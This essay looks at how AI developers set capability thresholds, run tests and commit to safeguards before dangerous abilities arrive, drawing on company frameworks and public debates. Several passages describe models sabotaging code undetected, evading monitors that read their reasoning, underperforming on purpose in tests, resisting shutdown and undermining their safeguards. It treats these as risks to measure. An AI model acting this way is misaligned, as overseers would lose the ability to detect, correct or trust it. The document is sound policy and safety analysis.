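# Responsible conduct of AI developers before dangerous capabilities arrive

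## What the interval before dangerous capabilities is

The interval before dangerous capabilities is the period in which an AI developer's current systems cannot help to cause severe, large-scale harm, but the developer expects that future ones may. A careful developer uses this time to decide which dangerous abilities to watch for, test its models for them, build protections, and settle what it will do if a test finds one.

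The interval can be short. In a September 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, judged that even the best models probably did little to increase the number of people who could make and use a catastrophic weapon. Anthropic (2026) writes in a post on its safety policy that by May 2025 it had turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low.

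### The basic terms

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could make severe, large-scale harm substantially more likely. A model can have a dangerous capability and never do any damage with it, because nobody asks it to or because the developer blocks the request. New capabilities usually appear first at frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

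In biology, the standard example is a model that can guide a novice through making a known weapon, as an expert adviser would. The Carnegie Endowment describes the ideal test of this ability. Researchers would give basic equipment and the model to determined, reasonably talented people with no training in the field, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers rely on substitutes such as exam questions or laboratory tasks with harmless organisms.

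OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post about its model Astra, defines the level of cyberattack capability that OpenAI calls Critical by two conditions, either of which is enough. A model meets the first if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them at every level of severity, with no human help. It meets the second if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

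Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI. Although it harms nobody directly, it counts as dangerous because it could bring every other capability sooner than anyone had planned for. When Anthropic assessed its model Claude Opus 5, it checked whether the model came close to substituting for its research staff and whether AI had dramatically sped up the company's progress.

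Loss of human control is the hardest of these dangers to define. One example would be a model that writes much of its developer's code and inserts sabotage that the monitoring systems fail to detect. The model would need both the ability to do this and a disposition to do it. Developers use "misalignment" for aims or behaviour that depart from what they intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that their known misalignment should do little harm, and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely.

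A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Anthropic's newest release, for example, offers one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards. This arrangement works only while the developer keeps control of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

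### Why there is no single interval

A developer can be past the end of the interval for biological weapons but still far from the end for automated research. A smaller company may be far from both. So whether dangerous capabilities have arrived depends on the capability and the developer.

Even then, the answer tends to be late and unclear. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it applied its biological precautions while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm, according to a copy of the company's page kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents. Anthropic describes the same experience as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it cannot confidently claim that they are safe, but passing does not prove that they are dangerous. The company supported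 an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Nobody can say exactly when the interval for biological weapons ended, if it has ended.

OpenAI's interval before dangerous cyber capabilities ended more visibly. The company had rated its earlier GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Test results and expert opinion then led it to conclude that it could not rule out critical capabilities in its next model, and it announced this a day later. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

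The table shows where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in December 2026. OpenAI's ratings come from the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and risks at release. The ratings are quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length. The verdicts on Anthropic's newest model come from Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and those on the model before it come from the company's own assessment. Neither company has a formal rating of "near". The table uses the word when a developer judges that its model falls short of a capability but has reached the developer's next level down.

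| Capability | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a novice make a known biological weapon | Present: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol at High, 17 November 2026; source Mowshowitz | Present: Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026; source Anthropic |
| Attacking well-defended computer systems unaided | Present: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol at Critical, 17 November 2026; source Mowshowitz | No level given, but strong cyber safeguards on the general release, 9 November 2026; source Anthropic |
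| Developing a novel biological weapon | Near: High, short of Critical, 17 November 2026; source Mowshowitz | Near: Mythos 5.2 short of the threshold, 11 November 2026; source Mowshowitz |
| Automating AI research | Near: Astra at High, short of Critical, and Sol below High, 17 November 2026; source Mowshowitz | Absent: Mythos 5.2 short of the threshold, 11 November 2026; source Mowshowitz, who disagrees |
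| Escaping human control | No rating: not one of the tracked categories, 17 November 2026; source OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) | Absent: risk of misalignment "low", 11 November 2026; source Mowshowitz |

The entries on automated research concern models released eight days apart, and they seem contradictory partly because the companies use different thresholds. In the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework, High meant roughly that the model helped each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer working as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold is considerably higher, requiring substitution for its staff or dramatic acceleration, so the ratings do not show that OpenAI is further along. They also do not settle whether Anthropic's assessment is right. Mowshowitz thinks it is not, and cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up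 research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is relevant to acceleration but does not show whether a model could replace the staff. Anthropic had also revised this threshold, and the one for novel weapons, by the time of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, so when an interval ends depends partly on where a developer has most recently set its threshold.

There is more agreement about novel weapons, but it is not very reassuring. Anthropic defines the threshold as functionally replacing the rare expert talent that limits such work, and said in September that it held "with some uncertainty" its judgment that the threshold had not been met. For Mythos 5.2, the company had teams of experts work with the model on hard scientific problems, including one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without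 the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's judgment but doubts that this way of testing will give advance notice of when the threshold will be met.

Outside testing also suggests slow change. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model was highly capable, but that its changes from its predecessors were mixed, with no distinct step up in biology. Such gradual change gives no clear warning, which may be why developers have stopped waiting for one. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic added protections against novel weapons with the Mythos 5 generation, though it judged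 the model to be below its threshold for such weapons.

The entry on human control is the least like a measurement. Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk "very low" for Opus 5 and "low" for Mythos 5.2. In some tests, OpenAI's latest model is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the system card that Mowshowitz summarises. He believes that, for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

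### How rules for the interval arose

People asked AI developers to prepare long before any developer had a dangerous model to prepare for. The main steps each added a demand:

- 2001: In *Creating Friendly AI*, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked anyone building a self-improving AI to design benevolent goals into it from the start, before it grew powerful enough to resist correction.
- 2017: The Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up at a conference in California, called on developers to plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact and to cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety.
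- 2018: In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building highly autonomous, broadly superhuman AI first, and to help that rival instead.
- 2023: Anthropic in September and OpenAI in December published the first safety frameworks, in which a developer names abilities in advance and ties stronger safeguards to them.
- 2024: At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France.
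- 2025 and 2026: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, with its code of practice, began to turn the publishing of such a framework from a voluntary act into a duty.

OpenAI correctly says that it wrote its framework well before models approached the levels in it, but the first Critical rating came less than three years after the first edition.

### Why acting early is hard

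Preparation is easiest at the start of the interval, when there are few users to inconvenience and no product to withdraw, but that is also when the evidence is weakest. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can still change its course easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

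The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, describes a related problem called the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a capability may arrive suddenly, before they are prepared. Collingridge worried mostly about entrenchment, the way a society comes to depend on a technology, while Bengio and colleagues put more weight on how quickly new capabilities can arrive.

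The drawbacks of taking precautions too early are easy to underrate. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, large language models were essentially chat programs, but by 2026 they browsed the web, ran code and carried out long tasks by themselves. Anthropic left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, reasoning that it could not specify the right ones for models several generations away. Detailed rules would have been written for a different sort of machine and could easily have addressed the wrong dangers. Precautions also burden people who mean no harm. According to a summary on the page of EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI warned at the November launch that stricter cyber safeguards might affect some of the vulnerability research and security testing that defenders do.

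Waiting also has drawbacks, and for AI some of them are permanent. A developer can add a filter late to a service that it runs itself, but it cannot recall weights that it has published or that a thief has copied.

An if-then commitment, a promise to have particular safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a particular ability, is an attempt to avoid the dilemma. The Carnegie Endowment recommends it as a compromise between people who expect a capability soon and people who expect it late or never. The developer adds the safeguards soon if the capability is close, and does little more than run tests if it is far off. The scheme assumes that someone can tell when a model has the ability. Anthropic had hoped to show other companies and governments its evidence when a model crossed a threshold, and persuade them to act too. In biology, however, its models passed the tests it had, and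 there was real doubt about what passing them meant. Anthropic could act on that doubt itself, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to act.

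## Taking the risk seriously while judging one developer's distance separately

Arguments about what an AI developer should do now often conflate the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe with the claim that this developer's systems are close to being able to cause one. These claims need different evidence. The case for the first is mostly reasoning about what very capable systems could do, and how hard it would be to control them or keep them from people who would misuse them. The second depends on one company's models and its plans for the next year or two, and the company can test much of it.

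People can worry about catastrophe without believing it is near. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is one of the best-known arguments for the danger. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) pointed out that Bostrom did not base his argument on any prediction that superhuman AI was about to arrive.

### Four combinations of yes and no

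A developer for which both claims are true needs strong, working safeguards before it trains or releases anything more capable, and has to delay if it cannot provide them. OpenAI put itself in this position when it rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks.

If advanced AI could be catastrophic but a developer is still far from developing it, the developer can continue its work. It has to regularly check how far away it is, rather than assume, because the distance will shrink as its models improve. It should also start early on any safeguard that takes a long time to build.

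Even if a technology is harmless, a developer can be close to an ability on the usual list of dangers, though not to catastrophe itself. For example, a model might explain every step of making a pathogen to a novice who still fails because they lack materials or laboratory skill. In that case extra safeguards waste money, but the developer would need good evidence that those obstacles hold, since a mistake could do great harm.

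If both claims are false, the developer owes the public what any software company does, such as honest advertising and care with personal data.

### Two bad inferences

Being far from dangerous capabilities does not imply that the risk is unreal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a crude version of this inference in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019): machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. A more respectable version tends to appear when a new model disappoints. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, some people seemed to move towards the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who argue that AI will change the world slowly, as electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor called this shift strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), even though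 it was towards their own view, because they thought one product update was far too little evidence to change anyone's view of the whole course of AI.

The opposite mistake is to think that because the risk is real, every project is about to cause a catastrophe. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, encountered this in 2010 after writing about OpenCog, his open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. Commenters told him they hoped the project would fail so that it did not kill everybody. Many had taken their views from the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Goertzel was an adviser to the institute, which had helped to fund OpenCog. He replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

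The Scary Idea, as he put it, is that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a design for making it provably harmless is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. He denied that this was the likely result of work such as his. Since he had never found a careful statement of the argument, he assembled one from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
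- Human values are so fragile that an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into indifference or hostility.
- Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it, an event known as a hard takeoff.
- A hard takeoff that starts from a system without provable safety will probably end badly.

He found the premise about random minds plausible and disputed the rest. He thought human values had changed many times and looked fairly robust. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He thought nobody could say how a takeoff would end until researchers had experimented with early systems. He also doubted that provable safety was feasible, and if it wasn't, waiting for it would mean waiting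 forever. So he proposed to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, study their ethics along with their intelligence, and then let humanity decide whether to continue or pause.

Goertzel was right that a disaster can be possible without being likely. But his plan depends heavily on progress being gradual, and he named no result from the toddler-level AI systems that should make anyone stop. A developer that builds in order to learn needs to decide beforehand which findings would make it change course.

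### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule keeps the two claims apart. A precaution is worth taking if

e × p × H > C

where H is the harm, p is the chance that this developer crosses the danger threshold in a given period, e is the share of the harm that the precaution would avert, and C is its cost. Crossing a threshold does not guarantee a disaster, so H has to be an average. If crossing would lead to a $10 trillion catastrophe one time in a hundred, H is $100 billion. The claim that AI could be catastrophic goes into H, and the claim that this developer is close goes into p. Both bad inferences amount to reading one of these numbers off the other.

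With invented figures of $100 billion for H and 0.5 for e, each precaution averts half the harm, so it pays whenever p is greater than C divided by $50 billion.

| Precaution (invented) | Cost | Pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| A testing and planning programme | $20 million | 0.04% |
| A delay to one release | $500 million | 1% |
| A halt to development | $5 billion | 10% |

A developer that puts its chance of crossing the threshold at 0.5% should fund the programme but turn down the delay and the halt. Precautions that impose little burden make sense even for a developer that is far from the threshold, but burdensome ones need evidence that it is near.

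The example overstates the value of the testing programme, since a test averts harm only if someone acts on the result. It may slightly understate the value of the halt, which would be worthwhile at any p above 5% if it averted all the harm. The period p covers should be at least as long as the safeguard takes to build. Otherwise the developer could find p comfortably low every year until it was too late to start building.

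Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends cheap precautions on similar grounds. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that risk management of the kind nuclear regulators practise could take decades to develop for AI. Solid evidence about weapons assistance may not exist until a model can give that assistance. He therefore wants developers to put out rough if-then commitments early and revise them often, as they do with their products. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

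His advice fits the rule because a rough commitment takes little effort to write. If it includes a promise to halt, keeping it will take much more once the condition is met, but by then the developer will have evidence that it is close enough to dangerous capabilities to justify halting.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assigns permanent harm a dollar value, like any other harm, and the result depends heavily on that value. If H were $100 trillion, the $5 billion halt would be justified once p passed 0.01%. Some people would set H higher still for human extinction, because it also prevents all future lives, and a high enough H justifies any precaution, however far a developer is from dangerous capabilities. Someone who reasons this way is using the same formula with a higher H, so they will not accept that costly precautions need evidence of nearness, and pointing out a developer's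 distance will not persuade them.

The formula also covers only one period at a time and has no term for the value of keeping a choice open. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently gives up the choice to withhold them.

Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, who have no say in its decisions, so a company that counted only its own losses would use far too small an H. But outsiders also bear part of C if a halt delays something they need. Goertzel, who thought AGI would help to cure diseases, described avoiding it over speculative worries as "killing my grandma". Even if the sum includes everybody's gains and losses, it is debatable whether a company may expose people to a small chance of disaster without asking them, just because the total is favorable. A cautious developer might require the benefits to exceed the risk by a wide margin.

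The chance p covers only this developer's own crossing. A company with a negligible p can still publish a training method that saves a leading rival six months, and the formula would not count this against the company. A halt also prevents less harm than it seems to if a less careful rival carries on.

Then there is p itself, which may be little better than a guess.

### The objection to using probabilities

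Narayanan and Kapoor think that calculations like these should not be the basis for policy on AI catastrophe. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes AI as a general-purpose technology whose effects will take decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They argue that a sound probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so the estimates are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of each policy are also uncertain, and sometimes it is unclear whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few companies might contain a dangerous system, or it might leave everyone dependent on a few points of failure.

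Narayanan and Kapoor also set apart what they call speculative risks, where further research could show that the true risk is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, before further measurements ruled that out. They count catastrophic misalignment as speculative and nuclear war as not. They favour resilience, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm, instead of restrictions on who may have AI. They particularly like "no regret" measures such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which help whatever AI turns out to be.

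The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that the distinction between speculative risks and other risks fails, because skilled forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, in one case by a factor of ten. It compares the situation to early March 2020, when some observers saw the coronavirus spreading fast and expected a pandemic, while others thought this required too many unproven assumptions. The group argues that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if one were sure of safety.

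The AI Futures Project is more convincing about the word "speculative", but its argument doesn't remove the doubt about the numbers. How much that doubt matters depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose, in the invented example, that a developer's advisers put p anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. The company can fund the $20 million programme without resolving their disagreement, since every estimate is above the 0.04% needed to justify it. But the same range doesn't help it decide on the halt. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion, since a no-regret measure is one that is worth taking under almost any estimate. A developer's p is also easier to estimate than the odds of a world catastrophe, because the developer can test its models against the threshold.

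In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but argued that its cyber and biological risks called for extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They agreed that misuse is a real risk and that slow adoption does not protect against it, since attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change their habits. But they want a stronger justification for any restriction based on anticipated harm, especially when it restricts companies because of what other people may do with their tools. They also think restrictions gain a few months at most, because publicly available models are only that far behind the best ones. They would rather put the effort into defending hospitals,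 schools and power grids, and into screening orders for synthetic biology.

Most of this concerns what governments may force companies to do. A developer that chooses to test its own models or hold back a release is not coercing anyone, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence. The estimate of a few months still matters to developers because it lowers e for any safeguard that works only while nobody else has the capability.

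### Whether it is too early to do anything useful

Some people accept that AI could one day be dangerous but think nothing sensible can be done about it yet. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this view in Splinter's February 2015 interview, *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but that nobody could work on it productively now.

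Ng saw no path from existing software to an evil machine, and he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He pointed out that the translation systems of the time had processed far more parallel Chinese and English text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He was more worried about jobs. A year later he told a conference that he had no objection to committees studying the danger but did not want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016). In 2017 he was still suggesting that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years (Stanford GSB, 2017).

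In the rule's terms, Ng thought that p was tiny and that e was close to zero because nobody knew what would help. The point about e deserves more attention than it usually gets, because spending on a danger that one cannot affect is a waste, however large the danger.

Russell replied in 2019 that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes, as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the earth in 2069, people would not wait until 2068 to start work, because they could not know in advance how long it would take. He also thought the comparison with Mars was false, because companies are putting huge resources into more capable AI, while nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe.

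The asteroid is an easier case than AI, because astronomers can predict the date of impact and engineers know what they have to deflect. The comparison still answers Ng's point about timing, but it supports preparation by the field as a whole. It gives no reason to think that Baidu was close to a disaster in 2015 or should have halted any of its work.

Ng was probably right about Baidu, but he was mistaken to watch for sentience and malice, because the abilities that developers now treat as dangerous require neither. A model that can break into well-defended computer systems is dangerous if the wrong person uses it. Less than twelve years after Ng's interview, OpenAI concluded that it had such a model.

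### Whether anyone will see it coming

Waiting for evidence that dangerous capabilities are near is reasonable only if the evidence will come in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it will not in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

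Yudkowsky's explanation is that people fear looking foolish more than they fear the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving socially acceptable. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm. He expects plenty of signs that AGI is coming, but none short of AGI itself that will persuade everyone it is time to act.

Some of his reasons are historical. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he was running one. People further from the work had even less idea, because a technology arrives when the best-informed team can build it, while everyone else judges by what they know themselves. Researchers also judge difficulty by their present tools, although a few years later a student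 can often easily do what is hard now.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. Most of the panel agreed that AGI was very far off. After a silence, two offered tentative answers.

The cases show that experts can be badly wrong just before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens, since Yudkowsky chose them because the experts were wrong. He grants that people have also said a breakthrough was decades away and been right. His prediction that no sign would bring general agreement has held up well in biology, where even Anthropic was unsure after seeing its own test results. OpenAI's announcement about Astra was more like an alarm, but it concerned one ability at one company and came after the ability had arrived.

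Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, proposed identifying in advance the achievements that would warn of human-level AI while there was still time. He called them canaries. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this works only if ample time passes between those achievements and the arrival of human-level AI.

Yudkowsky asks people who intend to work on the problem later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they can with present knowledge, then to do some useful work on it and publish it. This is a modest request, and the rule above easily justifies it. Doing this also guards against his main worry about "later", that putting the work off becomes a habit.

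### Who should judge the distance

A developer knows more than anyone else about how far it is from dangerous capabilities. It has unreleased models and knows what it will train next. Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed team counts in the developer's favour, because outsiders may think a capability is years away when it already exists inside a company.

The developer also has a stake in the answer. A verdict of "near" can mean delay and expense, which tempts the developer to find p low. It can also be tempted to find p high, because seeming close to something enormously powerful may help attract investors. Almost everyone in these arguments has had a stake of some kind. Ng worked for a company that was building AI products, Goertzel would have had to give up OpenCog if he had accepted the Scary Idea, and MIRI depended on donors who took the danger seriously. These interests don't make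 them wrong, but they are a reason not to let any interested party settle the matter alone.

A sensible arrangement is for the developer to do the measuring and for someone without a stake in the outcome to see the methods and results. The burden of proof should be on the developer, because it has the information. For a small company with weak models, this need not take much work. Unlike Fermi, who had nobody ahead of him, a company two years behind the frontier can compare its models with those of the leading developers, so it doesn't need to forecast the future of AI.

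### What a developer far from the frontier owes

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that such a company can copy and fill in. Its pre-frontier measures apply from the day the company adopts the policy, and its much heavier frontier measures take effect once the company's models are no longer well behind the frontier.

The company begins by stating which dangers it is watching for. METR suggests three: help with chemical or biological weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and automated AI research that outpaces work on safety. A company can add others. One possible definition of catastrophe, given in a footnote, is thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

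To count as pre-frontier, the company has to meet three conditions:

- Its models score below chosen marks on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- They also score below chosen marks on tests related to each danger, and METR wants these marks well under the scores of human experts and leading models. On one multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, for instance, experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%.
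- The company has not specially trained its models on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

A model loses pre-frontier status as soon as it fails any one condition. The condition about data is useful because a specialised model could score poorly on general tests and still be dangerous in biology.

The company runs these tests during development and again before each release. When a test has the model act as an agent, using tools over many steps, METR expects the company to make a real effort at elicitation, or bringing out the most the model can do. The company tries several software set-ups around the model, trains it to use tools, and reads the transcripts for simple failures that might hide an ability. It also estimates how much more computing power would push its models past the thresholds.

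A named person or team is responsible for all of this. The company publishes its scores with each release, and every three to six months it gives an outside auditor the scores and its forecast of when its models will reach the marks. The chief executive and staff also get forecasts, so they have time to prepare. When a model reaches a mark, the responsible team tells the chief executive, the auditor and the rest of the company. A committee must approve any change to the policy at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company publishes the new version with links to the old ones.

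Under the frontier measures, the company tests for the dangerous abilities directly, trying as hard as an attacker who had the weights would. Before it trains a leading model further, it must argue in writing that the next step will not cross a danger threshold without the right safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument. It repeats the full tests at least every six months, and whenever a model uses four times the effective computing power of the last one fully tested. If it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts frontier development until it can.

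The policy ends with accountability measures. Staff can report breaches anonymously, one person is responsible for compliance, and an outside organisation audits it every year. METR warns that the frontier measures may be inadequate for the most advanced developers.

This is roughly what the expected-value rule recommends. Running some benchmarks and talking to an auditor a few times a year costs little, and the expensive duties begin only once there is evidence for them. But the company chooses its own marks and could set them too high to ever reach. At the pre-frontier stage, the auditor receives information but cannot reject the marks. METR also concedes that simple benchmarks are only an approximate guide to dangerous abilities. The pre-frontier measures also don't limit publishing weights or research, so they don't address the help that a small developer may give to others.

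The template's reference scores come from 2024 models, and METR's example of a general mark is one below the frontier of early that year. At that time, a model behind the frontier was also some way from most dangerous capabilities, because the frontier models had not reached them either. This is no longer true for biology and cyberattacks. If publicly available models trail the best by only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, a company can be behind the frontier and already past the threshold. A company filling in the template in December 2026 should therefore set its marks by the last models that their developers judged safe without special safeguards, however far the leaders have advanced since.

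## Naming in advance the capabilities that call for action

Before a developer can measure how close it is to a dangerous capability, it must define that capability. Developers do this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability named in advance that call for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share.

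### From a harm to a threshold

A developer can set capability thresholds more soundly by starting with the harm than by drawing a line on the scale of an existing test. Google DeepMind says in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that it identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines each threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. The full procedure is to describe how the harm would come about, find the step that AI could make easier, state the ability that would do so, set the capability threshold, and set an early-warning threshold below it.

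Suppose the harm is an attack with a known biological weapon. The developer first describes the attack from beginning to end: a small group decides to kill many people, chooses an agent, obtains materials, produces the agent and releases it. The description has to include who the attackers are, because a state programme and a few amateurs face different obstacles.

Next, the developer looks for an obstacle that a model could remove. Amateurs lack both materials and a specialist who can tell them why their work is failing. A chat model might fill the specialist's role, though it cannot supply materials.

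The developer then states the ability in terms of what the model does for a particular person. For example, "can guide people with basic technical training through making and using a known weapon, as an expert would" specifies the person, the task and the standard of help. "Knows a lot about biology" is too broad to be useful, because it could also describe a library.

To turn this into a capability threshold, the developer has to decide how much help is too much and what to compare it with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 such groups would succeed without AI, and the developer sets the threshold at 3 in 100. If each new model raises the chance of success by a fifth over the previous model, no single release looks alarming, but the seventh passes the threshold. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline lets the developer see the total increase. OpenAI's *Preparedness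 Framework* (2025) compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI.

The last step is to set the early-warning threshold, a lower level that leaves time to prepare. In this example, it could be the ability to diagnose failures in harmless laboratory work as well as a specialist does. How much lower it should be depends on how often the developer tests and how long the safeguards take to build. If the developer tests every six months and the safeguards take nine months, a model might pass the warning level the day after a test, so the developer needs about fifteen months between the two levels.

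Those months are hard to convert into a level of ability. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records in its list of past changes that the company dropped this figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to say confidently how large the buffer should be.

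Google DeepMind has two kinds of threshold below its critical levels. An "alert threshold" sits slightly below a critical level, and a model that reaches it may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. "Tracked capability levels", which the company added in April 2026, mark abilities that could cause significant but less than severe harm. A model at a tracked level already poses a risk that the company has to manage, even if no later model reaches the critical level.

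OpenAI uses its High level for AI self-improvement partly as an early warning. It expects the Critical level to require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and says it must have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High.

### Which capabilities deserve a threshold

A developer could run this procedure on dozens of imaginable harms, so it needs a way to choose. Karnofsky proposed criteria in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment. A tripwire capability is an ability whose appearance triggers the "then" part of an if-then commitment. He wanted a good one to meet four conditions:

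- It connects to a plausible account of how a model with the ability would endanger society.
- Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards. If the safeguards are easy, the developer can simply adopt them.
- Without those safeguards, the expected damage is very high compared with what they cost.
- A model might have the ability fairly soon, before the safeguards are ready.

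OpenAI uses five criteria to choose the areas it tracks. Like Karnofsky, it requires a plausible path to harm and severe damage, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be impossible on that scale with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, the ability must be measurable.

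Karnofsky's conditions about difficulty and timing help a developer decide what to plan for now, much as the cost rule in the previous section does. OpenAI's measurability condition has a less welcome effect, because dangers that fail any of the five criteria go into a list of "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical level. The list includes models that replicate themselves and resist shutdown, models that underperform on purpose in tests, and models that undermine their own safeguards. These abilities are among the hardest to measure, and some of them would make every other measurement less reliable.

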